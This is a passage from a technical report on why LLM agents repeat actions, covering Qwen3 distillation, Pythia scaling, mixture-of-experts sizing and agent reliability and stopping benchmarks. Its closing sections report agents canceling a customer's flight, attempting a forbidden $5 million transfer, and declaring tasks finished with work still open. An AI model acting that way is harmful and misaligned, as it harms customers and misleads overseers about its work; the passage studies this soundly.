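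But distillation improved Qwen3-8B more than reinforcement learning did when Alibaba tried both on the same early version of the model, using only mathematics and coding problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with reinforcement learning and to 74.4% with distillation, which took a tenth of the computing time. Distillation also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Alibaba concludes from this that distillation helps a model explore, but the difference is one problem out of 30.

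Distillation could therefore either increase or reduce looping in small Qwen3 models. A student may learn its teacher's easy behaviors better than its hard decisions, which is one explanation for the gap between OpenThinker3 and its teacher. In the second phase of Qwen3's distillation, however, the student generates text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for it. If the student starts to repeat itself in that text, this training could teach it to break out of the loop.

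If *TIDE* used the original release, its Qwen3 pairs are better matched than they appear. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both went through distillation, so they differ mainly in size and architecture. Qwen describes the improvements in the July models but not the post-training that produced them.

### Separating size from training in generated text

Few developers release models that differ only in size. One exception is Pythia, a family of eight dense models trained on the same data in the same way. Its developers also published 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used these to study the effects of size and training length separately. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning, and repeated parts of the work with OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

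The main test used 95 questions with short lists of correct answers, and asked for more answers than exist. One prompt asked for 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The model used greedy decoding and had to fill the other 20 places. The team classified each item as correct, a repetition or a hallucination, meaning a new but false answer.

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, repeated themselves less and hallucinated more. More training had the same effect on a model of fixed size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9B model mainly repeated itself. As training went on, correct answers and hallucinations replaced many of the repetitions. Instruction tuning also shifted models from repetition toward hallucination. Llama 3 70B was an exception. It gave fewer answers of every kind after tuning because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

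This is good evidence that size itself affects repetition, since the Pythia models were trained on the same data. But it also shows that longer training and instruction tuning can produce the same change. When a newer and larger model repeats itself less than an older and smaller one, as in three of the pairs in *TIDE*, we can't identify the cause from the reduction alone.

Later text experiments support both conclusions. In the star-graph task, model size had an effect when the training data was identical, while in the Jais 3 family further training removed the size trend.

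Ivgi and colleagues also found that models usually replaced repetitions with false answers instead of stopping. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, the average number of repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models got larger, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. In another test, the questions were about people who don't exist, so every answer was wrong. The share of hallucinations was about 15% for models with under one billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones.

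Within a single list, models tended to give correct answers first, then hallucinations and finally repetitions. Larger models seem to take longer to run out of new things to write, which would fit the high loop rates of frontier models on long tasks. The comparison is loose because a model writing a list, unlike an agent, gets no feedback. For an agent, the closest equivalent of a hallucination would be a new action that doesn't help, and neither the Loop Ratio nor the loop rate counts those.

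### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In the Qwen3 pairs, even the word "larger" is ambiguous. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens, and the other part, called the feed-forward network, processes the result. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks instead, called experts, and each token uses only a few. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, every layer handles a token as follows:

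1. Attention produces a list of numbers, x, that represents the token in its context.
2. A small network called the router uses x to compute a score for each of 128 experts.
3. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 120.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

If sᵢ is the score of expert i and Eᵢ(x) its output, the result is

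y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

Both sums run over the eight selected experts, so the weights gᵢ add up to 1. The model has 48 such layers, each with its own router and experts, so different tokens can take different routes through the model. An extra term in the training loss penalizes sending most tokens to the same few experts.

Qwen gives the model's size as 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active. From these figures, one can estimate how many parameters belong to experts. Let E be the number in the experts and S the number that every token uses, both in billions:

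E + S = 30.5

E × 8 ÷ 128 + S = 3.3

The solution is E ≈ 29.0 and S ≈ 1.5, so each token uses about 1.8 billion expert parameters and 1.5 billion shared ones.

Qwen3-4B uses all its 4.0 billion parameters for every token. The larger model in the pair stores 7.6 times as many parameters but uses 18% fewer for each token. Apart from attention over a long history, it does slightly less computation per token than Qwen3-4B, spread over 48 layers instead of 36.

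The Loop Ratio fell in 8 of the 10 Qwen3 comparisons even though the number of active parameters also fell, so more computation per token can't have caused the drop. The cause could be the greater number of stored parameters, the extra layers, or something about the mixture-of-experts design itself.

The routing step gives no obvious reason to expect more or fewer loops. The router's choice depends only on x, so an agent that receives the same input again gets the same experts and probabilities. A dense model also produces the same probabilities when its input repeats. Routing more likely affects looping indirectly, through the extra stored parameters, which may help most when the next useful action depends on knowledge and less when it takes a long calculation.

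### Estimating an equivalent dense size

A common rule of thumb compares the two designs by taking the geometric mean of total and active parameters:

Equivalent dense size ≈ √(total × active)

For 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, this rule gives about 9.5 billion, or 10.0 billion with the exact counts. The Qwen3 pairs would then compare a 4B model with a model of about 10B, an increase of about 2.5 times instead of 7.6. This would be similar to the increase in the Mistral pair.

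The rule is a rough guide. It gives the same answer for a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters as for one with 15 billion and 6 billion, and it does not account for the number of experts or the quality of the training. The scores in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* show how much the equivalent size depends on the task. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts.

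| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCL), no thinking | 57.6 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 58.6 |
| Tool calls (BFCL), thinking | 65.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Long texts (RULER), no thinking | 85.2 | 89.1 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| Long texts (RULER), thinking | 83.5 | 84.4 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2025, no thinking | 19.1 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
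| AIME 2025, thinking | 65.6 | 67.3 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 70.9 |

On long texts, the mixture-of-experts model scores between the dense 8B and 14B models, as the rule predicts. It scores between 4B and 8B on tool calls without thinking, and slightly above 14B on the AIME with thinking. Before post-training, it beat the 14B model on 10 of 15 benchmarks. Agent tasks draw on several of these abilities, so its equivalent dense size for looping could be anywhere from 4B to slightly above 14B. But it outscored Qwen3-4B on all six tests, so in practice it is the stronger of the two, however size is measured.

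The Jais 3 family allows a rough check of the rule on repetition itself, because its developers trained dense and mixture-of-experts models in nearly the same way. One mixture-of-experts model has 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters, so the rule gives it an equivalent dense size of 12 billion. After instruction tuning, 9.9% of its responses looped, compared with 14.1% for the dense 7B model and 6.5% for the dense 32B model. If the loop rate falls linearly with the logarithm of size between those two, a dense model with a rate of 9.9% would have about 16 billion parameters. That is fairly close to 12 billion and far from both 4 billion and 36 billion. However, this check covers only one mixture-of-experts model, and it measures loops in text, not in actions.

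A direct test for agents would be to run the original Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same tasks in the same harness. Both were trained by distillation and have similar general ability, so a large difference in looping would suggest that architecture is responsible. Adding Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B would show how looping changes with size among dense models with the same kind of post-training, and where Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, fits among them.

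## What fewer loops say about reliability

An agent that loops less wastes fewer steps, but it may still be unreliable. A reliable agent also gets the same result each time it does a task, copes with small changes in the wording or the tools, and stops when it can't do what the user asked. An agent can fail at any of these without repeating an action. Research from 2026 that measures these qualities separately finds that they don't simply improve as models become more capable.

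### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average isn't enough. They measure four properties with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it still performs when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
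- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks one.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allows that setting. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency of the agent's results is

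C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. It scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same average success rate, but it scores only 0.04 over many attempts. With just five attempts per task, luck would raise its expected score to about 0.23.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on customer service and barely on GAIA. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, so it gave users little warning about any one task. Rewording the instructions still caused large drops on GAIA for several models.

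Robustness, safety and the match between confidence and success generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run. "Size" here means a developer's product tier, since the developers don't publish parameter counts.

Repeated failure could also explain part of this result. An agent that fails a task all five times has a p of zero and scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. The team gives this as a likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Looping could raise the score, because an agent that gets stuck at the same point in every attempt is perfectly consistent. None of the twelve metrics counts repeated actions, so the study can't show whether models that loop less are more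 reliable in these ways.

A robust agent sometimes has to repeat an action, such as retrying a request that timed out, but the loop rate counts a retry that returns the same error. Most models did almost as well with simulated faults as without them, but the test may have been mild. According to the published pseudocode, the harness triggers a fault in 20% of calls and automatically retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent has to handle.

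Two agents with the same success rate can differ in whether their failures are predictable, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Similarly, an agent that always took the shortest route to a solution would never loop, but two imperfect agents can loop equally often and differ greatly in other ways.

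### Looping runs fail more often

In the CodeGym recovery figures, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one for all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. The failure rate averaged 59.5% with a loop and 33.4% without one, and the gap ranged from 17 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These gaps don't prove that loops cause failures, because hard tasks can produce both. Suppose half of an agent's runs are on easy tasks, where 20% loop and 20% fail, and half are on hard tasks, where 80% loop and 80% fail. Suppose also that, at each difficulty, runs with loops fail as often as runs without them. Overall, 68% of runs with loops then fail, compared with 32% of runs without them, because most runs with loops are on hard tasks. This gap of 36 percentage points is the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although loops cause no failures in this example.

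Long tasks can have the same effect, since they give an agent more chances both to loop and to make some other mistake. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 10.5 more actions than its other runs but only 6.5 looping actions, so they would still have been about four actions longer without the repeats. Failure can also cause looping, as when an agent's attempt has already failed and it starts repeating itself because it has nothing new to try.

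The results of DeLoop training give a rough test of whether loops cause failures. If loops caused the whole gap in failure rates between looping and loop-free runs, a looping run that became loop-free would succeed as often as the other loop-free runs. The gain in success would then equal the fall in the loop rate times that gap. The predicted gain is about 9 points for Qwen3-8B (51.2% of 17.2 points) and about 7 points for Qwen3-14B (30.6% of 23.1 points). The actual gains were 0.8 and 7.2 points.

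Loops therefore seem to explain few of the 8B model's failures but perhaps a good share of the 14B model's. The test is rough because training also made both models answer sooner, which could have made them fail some tasks they would otherwise have completed. The failure rates and the gains also come from different tasks. A better test would run each task many times with some randomness and compare looping and loop-free runs of the same task. That would hold difficulty constant, though a run that was already going badly could still be more likely to loop.

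### Failing without looping

*TIDE* compared four models' looping and performance on each FrozenLake task. Tasks with more looping generally had lower efficiency scores, but some tasks with few loops also had low scores. *TIDE* concludes that avoiding loops is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to improve during a run.

The paper's ALFWorld results show that a low loop rate is far from sufficient for success. Eleven of the seventeen entries had a Loop Ratio below 1%, yet their success rates ranged from 16% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84% for DeepSeek-R1. An agent can fail without repeating a cycle of actions, for example by searching the wrong rooms, misunderstanding the request or giving up. Calling a low loop rate "necessary" is also too strong for whole models, since thinking mode made Qwen3-4B loop more but also solve more tasks in BlocksWorld.

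An agent can also reduce its loops just by doing less. Chen and colleagues express this as an "activity ceiling". Suppose that compression has removed so much of the history that an agent can't tell whether it has already made a call. Each action it takes then has at least some probability δ of being a useless repeat. If it takes an average of W actions after the first compression, it makes at least δ × W looping actions on average. To keep that number at or below ε per task, it needs

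W ≤ ε ÷ δ

For example, if δ is 10% and the agent may make only 0.2 looping actions per task, it can take at most two actions per task on average. W excludes final answers and calls to the basic observation tool. The agent can loop less only by getting better at recognizing repeats, which lowers δ, or by taking fewer actions.

Qwen3-8B mostly acted less when the team trained it against loops with a higher learning rate. The table adds versions trained with other settings:

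| Training | Loop rate | Steps per task | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Standard DeLoop | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| Two passes over the training pairs | 1.7% | 2.9 | 25.3% |
| Higher learning rate | 0.7% | 1.6 | 19.3% |
| β of 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 17.3% | 2.1 | 16.3% |

Taking fewer steps doesn't guarantee fewer loops. The version with the lower β takes less than half as many steps as the standard version but loops in nearly three times as many runs.

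Standard DeLoop cut looping actions from 24.9% of the model's steps to 2.5%, but it cut repeats that returned something new only from 10.6% to 5.8%. If the model had just become less willing to repeat any call, both shares would probably have fallen by a similar proportion.

Agents also commonly fail other long tasks by stopping too early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients and gives them up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 21% reached the action limit. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit. A run that ends early can be free of loops and still leave a patient's case unresolved.

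Agents also waste steps after they have succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first produced a correct fix, across five models, two harnesses and three benchmarks. In the main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix with a later edit. If the agent checks something different each time, neither the Loop Ratio nor the loop rate counts these steps as looping.

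### Loops over longer runs

A small risk per step becomes a large one over a long run. If every step has the same independent 1% chance of being a looping action, 82% of 20-step runs avoid a loop, but only 13% of 200-step runs do. For 82% of 200-step runs to avoid a loop, the risk has to fall to about 0.1% per step. A better model can therefore loop in about the same share of its runs as a weaker one if it has half the risk per step but people give it tasks that take twice as many steps.

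In practice, the risk varies from step to step. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B took a looping action at each step on CodeGym, counting only the runs that reached that step. Chen and colleagues number the steps from zero.

| Setting | Steps 0–4 | Steps 5–9 | Steps 10–14 | Steps 15–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 2.3% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Compressed history | 4.1% | 22.3% | 32.8% | 42.8% |
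| Compressed history, after DeLoop | 0.8% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 25.7% |

With full history, the share of duplicate calls is six times as high at steps 15 to 19 as at the start. Later steps have more earlier calls to duplicate, and they also come from a different mix of tasks. The agent has already finished many of the easy tasks by then, so it is often struggling in the runs that remain. This selection is probably strongest after DeLoop training, when the average run lasts fewer than five steps. A loop may also sustain itself, since past actions in the history can make the agent more likely to repeat them.

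The shares include every repeat in a loop, so they overstate the chance that a new loop starts. With full history, 6.6% of actions were looping actions. If these had been independent, about 57% of runs of average length would have contained at least one. The actual loop rate was 29.0%, so repeats were concentrated in a minority of runs.

On long tasks, whether an agent gets out of its loops therefore matters more than whether it ever enters one. Suppose an agent starts a new loop at 1% of its steps, and each loop takes up 6.5 steps, Qwen3-8B's average number of looping actions per looping run. In 200 steps, it would enter about two loops and waste about 13 steps, which would usually leave enough steps to finish the task. An agent that starts loops equally often but never leaves them would get stuck in most of its 200-step runs, even though both agents would have a loop rate of about 87%.

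### Stopping when the task is impossible

Agents can't complete some tasks, for example because a tool is broken or the instructions contradict each other. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes two mistakes in deciding when to stop. In a "premature handoff", the agent gives up before it has enough evidence or has tried a reasonable remedy. In "over-persistence", it keeps going after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. Loops are one form of over-persistence, but an agent can also over-persist without looping, by trying many different remedies that can't work.

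Training a model to avoid loops could also make it give up too early. *Knowing When to Stop* classifies giving up on a temporary fault without retrying as a premature handoff. DeLoop training reduced how often Qwen3-8B repeated a call at points where a repeat would bring nothing new, from 16.5% of samples to 8.3%. But it also reduced the rate at points where trying again made sense, from 51.7% to 36.1%.

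*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete with the tools available, and found that continuing used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. The open Qwen models were substantially more likely to continue than the other models tested.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recognize useless search results but mostly kept searching, even when told how many useless results they had received. Only Llama-3.1-8B followed an explicit stopping rule, and only partly. The effective fix was to have the harness enforce the rule by ending the search after a set number of useless results in a row. The study covers a narrow range of sizes, so it doesn't show whether larger models act on their own judgments more often.

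In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments to measure stopping and task-solving together. Each pair has an ordinary task and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the ordinary task and, on the altered one, refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

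Across 17 models, agents passed an average of 80.6% of the ordinary tasks but only 59.1% of the altered ones. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed almost the same share of pairs (59.5% and 59.4%). Gemini completed more of the ordinary tasks (90.5% versus 76.5%), but Claude stopped correctly on more of the altered ones (79.0% versus 65.4%).

Being able to do a task didn't help an agent recognize when not to do it. Within each model, passing the ordinary task was almost uncorrelated with passing its altered version, with an average correlation of −0.10. Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping from one generation to the next, but models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse on altered tasks as they improved on ordinary ones. Of the altered tasks whose ordinary versions each model could do, DeepSeek V3.2 stopped correctly on 50.2% and the newer DeepSeek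 V4 Pro on 42.3%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem. Their study can't isolate the effect of size, since the models also differ in training and often in harness. Among Anthropic's models, the same measure rose with each tier, from 61.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 77.6% for Opus 4.7. Larger models may well be better at knowing when to stop, but the DeepSeek result shows that a newer, more capable model can be worse at it.

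Results for two models tested in both *TIDE* and *AgentAbstain* suggest that a model that loops less isn't necessarily better at stopping when it should. In *TIDE*, DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never looped, while gpt-oss-120b spent more than 9% of its actions in loops in ALFWorld and WebShop. *AgentAbstain* ran both models in the same harness. When a tool the task depended on had failed, gpt-oss-120b stopped correctly in 88.8% of the pairs whose ordinary task it could do, compared with 31.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. There were fewer than 40 such pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

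The most harmful mistakes in *AgentAbstain* involved no repetition. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a ticket. In another task, three models attempted a $5 million transfer they shouldn't have made, and it failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds. When the sign of trouble appeared during the run, 74% of failures to stop came after the agent had seen that sign in a tool's output.
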